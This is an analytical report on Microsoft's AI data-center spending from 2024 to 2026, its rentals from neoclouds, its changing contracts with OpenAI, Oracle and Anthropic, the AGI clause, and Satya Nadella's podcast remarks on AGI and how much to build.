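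For much of this time Microsoft was short of data-center space and power, which it had stopped buying. Hood said in October 2025 that over the past few years the company had lacked the space and power to run its chips, but hadn't really lacked chips. The dropped leases were for 2027 and later, so they can't have caused the 2025 shortage, but the 1.5 gigawatts of frozen self-builds were due sooner. Microsoft added about a gigawatt in April to June 2026, so at that pace the frozen sites equaled four or five months of growth. Freezing them probably made the shortage worse, but Microsoft would very likely have been short of capacity anyway.

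These statements are somewhat suspect, since "demand exceeds supply" is a flattering explanation for any disappointing number. But Hood didn't always use it. When Azure's growth disappointed investors in January 2025, she partly blamed Microsoft's own sales approach and said the problem was in ordinary cloud services, not AI. Azure's growth also sped up whenever Microsoft found more capacity. It rose from 31 percent at the end of 2024 to 43 percent in April to June 2026, and Hood said customers quickly bought whatever extra capacity her teams could free up.

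Some of Azure's shortage was also Microsoft's own choice. Microsoft gives new chips first to its own products, such as the Copilot assistants, and to its researchers, and Azure's customers get what is left. On the company's January 2026 call, Hood said Azure's growth would have been over 40 percent, instead of 39 percent, if it had received all the new AI chips of the previous two quarters. She didn't say how far over 40, but the example suggests that Microsoft could have eased the shortage for Azure's customers by giving its own teams fewer chips.

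### Renting from neoclouds

While it waited for buildings, Microsoft rented capacity that other companies could have ready sooner. These are the main contracts from the autumn of 2025:

- **Nebius** announced in September that Microsoft would pay it $17.4 billion through 2031 for capacity at a new data center in New Jersey. The figure could rise to $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes more.
- **Nscale**, a British company, and its Norwegian partner Aker agreed a $6.2 billion deal the same month for capacity in northern Norway. Nscale announced a much larger expansion in October, including a site in Texas.
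- **IREN**, a former bitcoin-mining company, announced in November that Microsoft would pay it $9.7 billion over five years for chips at its campus in Texas.
- **Lambda** announced a "multibillion-dollar" agreement on the same day as IREN, without giving a sum.

Bloomberg put Microsoft's total commitments to neoclouds at about $60 billion that November. If most of these contracts run for about five years, they come to around $12 billion a year, or about a tenth of Microsoft's capital expenditure in calendar 2025.

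These contracts are the best evidence that the shortage was real, because a company with spare data centers wouldn't commit to paying for another company's chips for five years. They also show that the pause cost Microsoft money, since it paid outsiders for capacity arriving at about the time its own frozen sites could have opened. But the contracts end in the early 2030s, which would suit a company unsure of demand after that.

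Some of the capacity Microsoft rents may have come late. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that IREN, a Microsoft supplier, took in $200 million from its AI cloud business in its latest quarter and pushed its target of over $4 billion a year back into 2027. Late delivery to Microsoft could produce results like these, but they don't prove that it happened.

### Nadella's forecast of cheap leases

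In February 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nadella predicted that the industry would overbuild. He said he was looking forward to leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, because the construction under way would bring prices down. If he was right, Microsoft had good reason to stop signing long leases in 2024 and wait for lower prices.

He has been right about the construction. The four biggest spenders (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) expect their combined capital expenditure to exceed $700 billion in 2026, according to Herrera. But there was no sign of cheap capacity by late 2026. In July Hood cited prices on the spot market, where companies rent computing power at short notice, as evidence that it was still scarce. She didn't give any prices, and Microsoft sells computing power, so she isn't a neutral judge of the market. But Microsoft's own costs were clearly rising too. In April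 it expected higher component prices to add about $25 billion to its 2026 spending.

Long contracts suggest that customers weren't waiting for prices to fall either. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has committed to paying for Microsoft's computing power until 2033. If it had expected a glut in 2027, it would have had good reason to commit to less computing power or sign a shorter contract.

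Nadella's forecast was about 2027 and 2028, so it could still come true. Much of what companies started building in 2025 and 2026 will open in those years, and a glut could appear quickly if demand slowed then. The spot price of chips can also move separately from building rents, so landlords could end up with empty space while the newest chips stayed expensive. But Microsoft didn't act as though it could count on the forecast. By November 2025, nine months after the interview, it was seeking leases again.

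In July 2026, Nadella still seemed to be considering the possibility of a bust. He told analysts that everyone was reading about 1873, when a financial panic followed a railroad-building boom. He expected ups and downs but thought the long-term shift to AI was clear. He thought the way to prepare was to have many kinds of customers in many places and to "run an efficient railroad".

### The changing forecast for 2026

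Microsoft has lowered its spending forecast twice in 2026, and some people read the first change as a new slowdown. In April it expected capital expenditure of about $190 billion for the calendar year, and in July it lowered this to about $175 billion. *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported that Microsoft had cut its forecast for fiscal 2027 and had calmed fears about runaway AI spending.

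The forecast was for calendar 2026, and only the accounting had changed. Microsoft had just lengthened the assumed life of its buildings, which moved some future leases out of capital expenditure. Hood said the company's plans were otherwise unchanged. Microsoft would still lease the same buildings, with no change to their opening dates or rent.

In October the forecast fell again, to about $170 billion, this time for a different reason. Microsoft had told investors to expect over $50 billion of spending in July to September 2026. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that it spent $45.2 billion. The accounting change can't explain the gap, because Hood had already included it in the $50 billion. Herrera reports that Hood blamed third parties for delivering capacity late. Late deliveries delay the start of finance leases, and Microsoft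 may also put off buying chips if it has nowhere to install them.

Microsoft's spending figures are consistent with a delay. The company spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a total of $170 billion for the year leaves about $52 billion for October to December, roughly the same amount as the July forecast left. Microsoft seems to have taken the missing $5 billion out of 2026 without cutting its plan for the last three months, and it presumably expects to spend most of that $5 billion in 2027.

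Other figures from the same quarter also don't suggest a slowdown. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives Azure's growth as 48 percent, the fastest in the period. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft opened 24 data centers and that about three quarters of its spending went on short-lived assets, including more expensive memory and storage. That share is the highest in the series, partly because the new accounting and late buildings keep some leases out of the long-lived part. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026) also reports that finance leases made up a smaller share of spending than before.

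Adding back the $15 billion that the accounting change removed gives about $185 billion for 2026, up 57 percent from $118 billion in 2025. If Microsoft's April estimate of the extra cost of components was right, the increase would be about 36 percent without that cost. Microsoft is still expanding quickly by either measure, but a good part of the increase comes from paying more for the same equipment.

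The late deliveries could still turn into a real cut if Microsoft drops some contracts after reviewing its neoclouds. The new accounting will make such a cut harder to see, because Microsoft's capital expenditure might barely change even if it signed far more or far fewer leases than before. Its future lease commitments would be a better guide, but investors get the full list only once a year, in the annual report.

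## What the contracts between Microsoft, OpenAI and other suppliers show

Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms of their partnership three times between January 2025 and April 2026. Each time, OpenAI got more freedom to buy computing power or sell its models elsewhere, and Microsoft got something in return, usually money or longer access to the technology. The companies published summaries of these agreements but not the contracts, so outsiders don't know the prices or what it would cost either side to leave.

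### January 2025: the right of first refusal

While Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to use any other. When OpenAI wanted capacity from the cloud company Oracle in June 2024, the three companies arranged it as an extension of Azure. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the US over four years. The same day, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced its exclusivity on OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal, which is the right to be offered that business first.

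Microsoft could therefore turn down work even if it had the capacity to do it. It separately approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

The other main terms were to run through 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and each company paid the other a share of some of its revenue. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the interface other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. OpenAI also made a "new, large Azure commitment," but neither company gave a figure.

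These terms help show whether OpenAI left or Microsoft turned it away, which TD Cowen's notes left open. Microsoft stopped signing leases in mid-2024, when OpenAI still couldn't leave without Microsoft's permission. If Microsoft had wanted all of OpenAI's future work and had been willing to build for it, it could have insisted from a strong legal position. Instead, it gave up exclusivity half a year later. This favors the explanation in TD Cowen's March note, that Microsoft had declined the work.

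The evidence for 2025 is less clear. OpenAI signed its largest contract with Oracle while the right of first refusal was in force, so Microsoft may have had the chance to take that business and declined. But some of it could have come under the separate approval for research and training. Microsoft was also short of power and buildings that year, so it may have had little choice because it couldn't deliver on time.

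### October 2025: a stake, a purchase commitment and more freedom

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has to consider a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's support, which gave Microsoft a good deal of bargaining power. OpenAI (2025) published the result on October 28.

Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion at the time. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, two years longer than before. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier terms had barred, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

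In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which GeekWire called a significant concession in return for the certainty of the Azure contract. Microsoft traded a chance at future work of unknown size for a guaranteed amount, which makes sense for a company that wants to keep a large customer without having to grow as fast as the customer does. OpenAI could also put products other than its API on any cloud, and sell API access to US national security agencies whichever cloud they used. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

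The $250 billion is an unusually large commitment for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (summarized by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). So Microsoft can count on being paid only if OpenAI grows quickly or keeps raising money.

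Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it another way to profit, without building anything. Microsoft disclosed in its annual report that new investors had diluted the stake to about 25 percent by June 2026, and that it had paid in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion. If OpenAI becomes worth $100 billion more, Microsoft's stake gains about $25 billion in value, even if all of the growth happens in Oracle's data centers. The stake can also bring losses. Microsoft recorded net losses on OpenAI of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly from an accounting effect of the October restructuring.

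### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Amazon and OpenAI announced a much larger partnership in February 2026. Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for businesses. This arrangement was hard to reconcile with Azure's exclusive rights. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers, according to the news site index.vn.

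On April 27 Microsoft announced that its license to OpenAI's technology, still running through 2032, was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Azure remained OpenAI's primary cloud and would get new products first, unless Microsoft couldn't support them and chose not to. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, but with a cap on the total.

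Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes Microsoft as giving up its exclusivity in exchange for ending its payments. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* explains that Azure had been the only public cloud to offer OpenAI's most capable models directly, which helped it win business customers in 2023 and 2024. By 2026, though, Azure had more customers than it could serve, so an advantage in attracting them was worth less.

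Some reports from late July 2026 that seem to describe a further revision are almost certainly about the April one. ProPakistani's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* reported on July 28 that the companies had revised their partnership "again". It lists a nonexclusive license through 2032, freedom to use any cloud, an end to Microsoft's payments and a cap on OpenAI's, all of which Microsoft had announced in April. 陆 (2026), writing ten days later in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, still dated the latest revision to April.

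### The AGI clause

For most of the partnership, Microsoft's rights depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025).

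Wired reported in June 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have limited Microsoft's access to technology OpenAI developed afterward. Microsoft would have kept the older models, but its Copilot assistants and Azure's customers could have missed out on newer ones. This would have been a serious problem because Microsoft had built much of its AI business on OpenAI's technology, and the same contract barred it from pursuing AGI independently.

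In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Wired later described this as a second threshold, called "sufficient AGI", which needed Microsoft's approval, while OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the company's general definition.

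The profit test would have protected Microsoft much more than the general definition. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so $100 billion in profits looked far off, although the reported wording was about what the systems could earn, which left room for an optimistic forecast. The general definition includes no number, and "most" tasks, "economically valuable" and "as well as a human" are all open to argument. A board that wanted to declare AGI could probably have found experts and test results to support it.

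The October 2025 agreement kept the clause but took the final decision away from OpenAI. After a declaration by OpenAI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what definition it would use. They did list what would change, and the April amendment then removed most of it:

| Microsoft's position | If the panel verified AGI, under the October 2025 terms | Since April 2026 |
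|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Continues through 2032, but exclusivity ends | Already nonexclusive, through 2032 |
| Azure's exclusive right to the API | Ends | Already gone |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | End | Continue through 2030 up to the cap, whatever happens to the technology |
| Access to confidential research methods | Ends (it ends in 2030 in any case) | No change announced |
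| Computing limits if Microsoft builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | Apply only before a declaration | No change announced |

The last row is a small exception to the pattern, since a declaration would have removed a restriction on Microsoft. That benefit would not have made up for losing the revenue payments and exclusivity.

heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* reports that since April the agreements continue regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft's announcement is narrower, and makes this promise only about the revenue payments. The clause may still matter for access to research methods, which cover models that OpenAI uses only internally or for research. These could be valuable if OpenAI starts keeping its best models to itself. But the largest sums no longer depend on AGI.

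When Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" in February 2025, such a declaration could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. An executive in his position would want customers, investors and judges to regard it as meaningless, whatever he privately believed about AI. At the 20 percent rate given in news reports, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft alone would be about $2.6 billion for 2025, and they were set to grow with OpenAI's revenue.

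Nadella may have been sincere, even though he had a financial reason to say what he did. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because being able to declare AGI gave it leverage over Microsoft, so its claims to be close to AGI deserve the same suspicion. The two companies' statements since the April amendment are somewhat easier to take at face value, because neither company now gains or loses nearly as much if someone declares AGI.

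### OpenAI's commitments to other suppliers

OpenAI's headline numbers mix plans, contracts and buildings. These are the main commitments for the comparison with Microsoft:

| Supplier | Date | Sum | Power | Status when announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate partners | January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | 10 GW | Plan |
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion | Not given | Three contracts |
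| Oracle | July to September 2025 | About $300 billion over about five years | 4.5 GW | Contract, part of Stargate |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | Not given | Contract |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | Not given | Contract |
| Amazon | February 2026 | Another $100 billion over eight years | About 2 GW | Expansion of the contract |

OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave come to about $460 billion. Its $250 billion contract with Microsoft, second in size only to Oracle's, brings the total to about $710 billion. Oracle's $300 billion shouldn't be added to Stargate's $500 billion, because the Oracle sites are part of Stargate. OpenAI took most of its new business elsewhere, but Microsoft's share, roughly 35 percent, is larger than coverage of the split would suggest.

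In late October 2025, Sam Altman gave a much higher total for OpenAI's commitments, about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had by then announced deals with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, each for many gigawatts. Those chips have to be installed in data centers, so adding the chip deals to the data-center deals can easily count the same capacity twice. The Nvidia deal was only a letter of intent, similar to the ones Microsoft had been letting expire.

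In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. That is less than half of Altman's figure, but part of the difference comes from the dates, because his figure covered about eight years and the contracts in the table also run past 2030. OpenAI probably became more cautious, or at least began presenting its plans more cautiously, but the two totals don't show by how much. Even OpenAI, the most ambitious buyer of computing power, was changing its plans for individual sites. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that it and Oracle had dropped a planned expansion of their main Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas.

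OpenAI used much less capacity than any of these totals. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that it had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before. That includes what it rents from Microsoft. The Abilene site began operating in September 2025 with only part of its planned 1.2 gigawatts ready. At the end of 2025, OpenAI therefore had about a fifteenth of the 30 gigawatts Altman had talked about.

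Comparing SemiAnalysis's 2028 forecast of about 9.5 gigawatts for Microsoft with OpenAI's 30 gigawatts makes Microsoft look unfairly timid, because the two figures describe different stages of development. The Microsoft forecast covers capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to be operating by then. OpenAI's figure is an ambition with no firm date, and a good part of it needs financing that didn't exist when Altman gave the number.

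### Oracle's contract and the profit Microsoft gave up

Oracle took on much of the business that Microsoft might have had. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's contract with Oracle requires it to pay an average of about $60 billion a year, starting in 2027. Before then, Oracle has to arrange the buildings and fill them with chips. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will be left with long leases and chips that lose value every year.

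In their November 2025 article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gave up about $150 billion of gross profit on Oracle's contracts with OpenAI. Gross profit is what remains of revenue after the direct costs of providing the service, such as chips, power and rent. The estimate depends heavily on the profit margin and on how much business it counts:

| Gross margin | Gross profit on $300 billion of revenue | Revenue needed for $150 billion of gross profit |
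|---|---|---|
| 14 percent | $42 billion | About $1,070 billion |
| 35 percent | $105 billion | About $430 billion |
| 50 percent | $150 billion | $300 billion |

Oracle told investors in October 2025 to expect margins of 30 to 40 percent on large AI contracts. At those margins, the estimate of $150 billion is reasonable if Oracle's business with OpenAI is well over $400 billion, but too high for the $300 billion contract alone. Oracle's early results were much worse than its forecast. The Information reported that Oracle made only about 14 cents of gross profit per dollar of revenue from renting out Nvidia chips in the three months to August 2025. New sites usually earn little while they are filling up, so margins could improve a lot, though they may not reach Oracle's forecast.

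The estimate also assumes Microsoft could have earned the profit. To do so, Microsoft would have had to deliver several gigawatts on OpenAI's schedule while its Wisconsin site was running late and it couldn't serve its existing customers. OpenAI would also have to pay in full. The work would have used money, power and buildings that Microsoft could use to serve other customers, possibly at better margins. The cost of declining is the profit on OpenAI's work minus the profit on whatever Microsoft did instead, which could be far less than $150 billion.

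Taking the work would also have made Microsoft much more dependent on one company. At the end of December 2025, Microsoft had $625 billion in contracted business that it hadn't yet delivered. It told investors on its call about that quarter that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of this, or roughly $280 billion. Adding Oracle's $300 billion would have raised OpenAI's share to about 63 percent. These figures partly support Nadella's worry about becoming a "hoster for one company".

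Contracts like these show who has agreed to bear which risk. Oracle bears the risk that OpenAI won't pay for the new sites. OpenAI bears the risk of owing more than it earns. Microsoft bears a smaller but still very large risk that OpenAI won't pay it, and its shares in OpenAI could lose their value. But contracts are poor evidence of what executives privately expect, because companies with identical forecasts can make opposite decisions.

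For example, suppose two companies think there is a 70 percent chance that demand for AI will be high enough to fill a new set of data centers. Each would make $100 billion if demand is that high, but its project would lose $300 billion if it isn't. The first company is a startup with $20 billion, so its owners can lose at most that much, and its creditors and suppliers would bear the rest. The second is a rich company that would have to pay the whole loss itself.

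| | Expected gain (70 percent chance) | Expected loss (30 percent chance) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $70 billion | $6 billion | +$64 billion |
| Rich company | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$20 billion |

The startup should go ahead and the rich company shouldn't, even though they expect the same demand. The numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI and Microsoft differ in roughly this way. OpenAI's commitments are many times its annual revenue. Microsoft has the highest credit rating and only about $40 billion of debt, so its creditors can expect it to pay what it owes. Oracle is harder to explain, because it already had over $100 billion of debt in late 2025 and took on the risk anyway, perhaps because it was a small cloud company with a rare chance to become a large one.

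### Microsoft's remaining dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI kept growing throughout this period. It was $24.1 billion in fiscal 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and $10 billion from July to September 2026, about two thirds more than the quarterly average for fiscal 2026. That quarter's OpenAI revenue was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

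OpenAI was similarly dependent on Microsoft. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which capefearadvisors describes as its largest supplier of computing power. By the end of that year, OpenAI had signed for hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity with other companies, but most of it didn't exist yet. How far OpenAI moves away from Azure won't be clear for some years.

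The $250 billion purchase was still planned in October 2026, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Even if the $10 billion that OpenAI brought Microsoft in three months had all been Azure purchases, OpenAI would need more than six years at that rate to spend $250 billion. Microsoft will have to supply OpenAI with much more computing power than it does now, or wait years for the full amount.

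By one estimate, OpenAI provides about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. In early 2026 Microsoft's AI business had annualized revenue of over $37 billion, up 123 percent. Applying that growth to the rest of the fiscal year gives full-year revenue of about $34 billion, and $24.1 billion from OpenAI would be 71 percent of that. The calculation is reasonable but rough, because Microsoft doesn't explain exactly what it counts as AI revenue, and the figure may not include OpenAI's revenue-share payments.

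Analysts have also wondered how much of the $24.1 billion comes from those payments. Jackson Ader of the investment bank KeyBanc told investors that he would be more positive about Microsoft's AI services if they made up more of the total. The services probably make up most of it, because even if OpenAI's revenue doubled from its 2025 level, a 20 percent share would bring Microsoft only about $5 billion a year.

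OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026, equal to about three months of revenue at the year's average rate. Large customers often pay some time after being billed, so the debt isn't a sign of trouble by itself. But if OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose payment for work it had already done as well as future business.

Microsoft limited how much more OpenAI business it would take on but kept a very large amount. Given these figures, it is hard to describe the pause as an exit from that business.

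Microsoft has found another large AI customer. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's commitment has since grown to at least $44.9 billion, and Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment from April to June 2026. Microsoft has also added Claude models to some Copilot products.

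Microsoft signed its deal with Anthropic little more than a year after it stopped leasing, which it wouldn't have done if it had simply lost faith in AI developers as customers. But Anthropic's commitment is less than a fifth of OpenAI's $250 billion. The deal makes Microsoft somewhat less dependent on OpenAI, while increasing the share of its future revenue that comes from young AI companies.

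## What Nadella has said about AGI and how much to build

The contracts show which risks each company accepted, but not what its executives expected from AI. Nadella has discussed his expectations at length, mainly in two interviews with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. The first came out in February 2025, while Microsoft was still cutting back, and the second in November 2025, when it was looking for capacity again. His views are more complicated than the common summary that he "doesn't believe in AGI", which he didn't say in either interview.

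### The growth test

Early in his February interview, *Satya Nadella*, Patel noted that Microsoft was making $13 billion a year from AI and said that, at its current growth rate, this would reach $130 billion in about four years. He asked what Microsoft would do with so much intelligence. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was growth in the whole economy.

Nadella argued, roughly, that AI will make intelligence abundant and cheap, like a commodity. In his view, most of the gains from a commodity go to the industries that use it, not to the companies that sell it. If AI makes those industries much more productive, the economy will grow faster, so anyone who compares AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect comparable growth. He called laboratories' announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" because announcing AGI doesn't show that any of this has happened.

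Nadella was loose with his growth figures, mentioning 10 percent, 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for developed countries within a couple of sentences before settling on "the world growing at 10%".

Nadella didn't apply the commodity argument to his own business. A few minutes earlier he had named hyperscalers as one of the likely winners from AI, and said that "at scale, nothing is commodity". His reason for treating models and data centers differently is that corporate customers want several suppliers and open-source models limit what anyone can charge for a closed one, but every model has to run in somebody's data center. This may well be right, though Microsoft sells data-center capacity and so has an interest in its being true.

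Meeting the growth test would also require something close to AGI. Patel pointed out that 10 percent growth would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while all the world's wages come to around $60 trillion. To add that much every year, AI would have to do a large part of the work people do now. Nadella replied that democracies can't function if only capital earns a return, and that society would have to value other kinds of work. He didn't dispute that AI would need to be that capable.

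### Why not $800 billion?

Patel then asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion if the world economy might soon grow by 10 percent a year and computing power was the limit on that growth.

"That is correct," Nadella said, and explained why he wouldn't do it. He said supply and demand have to match at some point, and a company that looks only at supply can get carried away by its own hype. He watches Microsoft's inference revenue, which is what customers pay to use models after training. He said this revenue doesn't have to match spending at every moment, but Microsoft needs proof that it can turn past investment into current demand. With that proof, it can invest more, "maybe exponentially".

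Patel objected that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, before there were any products to sell, and that the people who built the railways hadn't waited for ticket revenue. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella replied. Patel asked whether even some chance of such growth would justify spending hundreds of billions. Nadella answered that Microsoft needed computing power that could serve the next big model to customers as well as train it. He also expected overbuilding to make capacity cheaper later.

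This answers the literal question well, since no single company could have spent that much. $800 billion is more than two years of Microsoft's revenue, even at its late-2026 rate. Nadella was also right that fast growth wouldn't guarantee a profit for whoever paid for the data centers.

But Patel's question also applies to $120 billion or $160 billion, and the revenue rule works less well at those amounts. A data center takes about two years to build. If AI revenue grows tenfold in four years, it roughly triples in two, so a company has to start building now for about three times its current demand. It can't tell from current revenue whether that growth will continue, so it has to make a forecast, which will depend on how good it expects AI to become.

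Revenue is also a poor guide during a shortage, because it reflects how much a company can supply rather than how much its customers want. Microsoft was short of supply for all of 2025, but its executives could still see the orders they were turning down, so they weren't relying on revenue alone.

In early 2026 Microsoft's AI revenue reached an annual rate of over $37 billion, compared with the roughly $27 billion that the trend Patel had described would have produced by then. In hindsight, Nadella's rule was too cautious for 2025, although that doesn't mean ten times the spending would have been sensible.

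Nadella has given investors the same reasoning. In an answer about capital spending, quoted in Lockwood's *Satya Nadella*, he said real demand across Microsoft's products gave the company confidence in its spending. If its customers had only been training large models, he said, Microsoft would still be waiting for proof that anyone wanted the results.

### What a company with long timelines should do

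In the November interview, Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, the host asked a better version of the question. He asked how much a company should build if it thinks the kind of AI that Altman expects within three years will not arrive until around 2040. Chips lose their value in about five years, so any the company buys now will be worthless long before then.

Nadella divided the spending in two. He said a company should treat computing power for research as a research expense, and might plan to increase it tenfold every 16 months or two years. "The rest is all demand driven," he said. A company can build ahead of demand, he said, but it needs a demand plan that doesn't go "completely off kilter".

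This deals with Patel's February objection more directly, because the bet on a breakthrough gets its own budget and doesn't have to wait for revenue. But Nadella didn't say how large the budget should be, and he described very fast growth. Suppose research takes up 10 percent of a company's computing power and grows tenfold in two years, while everything else doubles. Research would then take up 36 percent, and 74 percent after another two years. Newer chips do more for the same money, so spending wouldn't rise as steeply as computing power. Even so, research would become the company's main use of computing power within a few years.

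Microsoft's plans suggest that Nadella did not expect AI to stall soon. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in the same interview that the company had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. He expected its new Atlanta site to provide ten times the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-5.

The 2040 date came from Patel, who suggested that Nadella expected Altman to be right eventually. Nadella neither agreed nor corrected him, and gave no date for AGI in either interview.

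Nadella gave a rough timescale for AI's economic effects. He said the Industrial Revolution spread for about 70 years before it showed up in economic growth, because people had to change how they worked. With AI, he said, the same process might take 20 or 25 years. He said he would "love to compress" 200 years of industrial change into 20, "if we're lucky".

This is close to the benchmark he gave in February. For example, an economy that grows by 1 percent a year for 200 years grows to about 7.3 times its original size. To grow that much in 20 years, it would need to grow by about 10.5 percent a year, or about 8.3 percent a year to do it in 25. Nadella was describing a hope, but it is a very ambitious one for someone considered a skeptic.

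### Does he believe in AGI?

The claim that Nadella doesn't believe in AGI comes partly from the podcast's notes for the February interview, which include the phrase "why he doesn't believe in AGI but does believe in 10% economic growth". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, but its text says only that he doesn't expect AGI anytime soon. There are four separate questions here: whether AGI is possible, whether it is near, whether one company will own it, and whether it will quickly raise growth.

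Nadella seems to think AI this capable is possible. In February Patel asked him whether AI would one day automate all cognitive labor, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected that cognitive labor keeps changing. If an AI agent sorted his email, he said, he would then review the three drafts that mattered. Patel asked whether AI would ever do the reviewing too. Nadella said it might, but people would then have a third kind of task.

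He also said that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work, which is nearly the same as saying AGI is possible. But he rejects the idea that people will have nothing left to do. Patel compared people to horses, which are still useful on some terrain but no longer have millions of jobs. Nadella replied that societies have valued this kind of labor for only about 200 years. That is a reason to think people could find other kinds of work, but it doesn't explain why AI couldn't do that work too.

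It is harder to tell whether he thought AGI was near, but in 2025 he probably didn't. He said in November that Microsoft would do research to prepare for "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" needed for superintelligence, which usually means AI well beyond human ability. Someone who expected superintelligence within two or three years would be unlikely to think it needed that many. But he also thought that scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, would continue to hold.

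Nadella was most skeptical that one company would own AGI. Patel described a model that learns on the job everywhere in the economy and combines everything its copies learn. If a single model like that became the most widely used in the world, Nadella said, "that's game set match and you shut shop." But he didn't think that would happen in every industry, country and type of customer at once. He noted that companies were already using several models for coding, much as they use several kinds of database.

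This belief affects what Microsoft builds. Nadella worried that a data center designed around one model could lose much of its value after a single technical breakthrough elsewhere. He also thought a company with the best model might suffer a "winner's curse", because anyone with good data could build on a capable open-source copy once one existed. Someone who expected one model to win everything would put being first ahead of flexibility.

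Nadella expected AI to have a large effect on economic growth, but not a quick one. Companies would first have to reorganize their work, as they did when spreadsheets and email replaced forecasts sent by fax. The law was another obstacle, because someone has to be liable for what an AI system does. He said that no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse. These obstacles would slow AGI's effect on the economy, and so on Microsoft's revenue, even if a laboratory built it tomorrow.

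### Altman's view

Altman, by contrast, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In February he wrote that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. That October he set a goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Altman and Nadella started from much the same view of the technology. Altman described intelligence as growing with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so each equal gain in intelligence takes several times as much computing power as the last. Nadella repeated this idea in his February interview and concluded that whoever could supply a lot of computing power would be a big winner.

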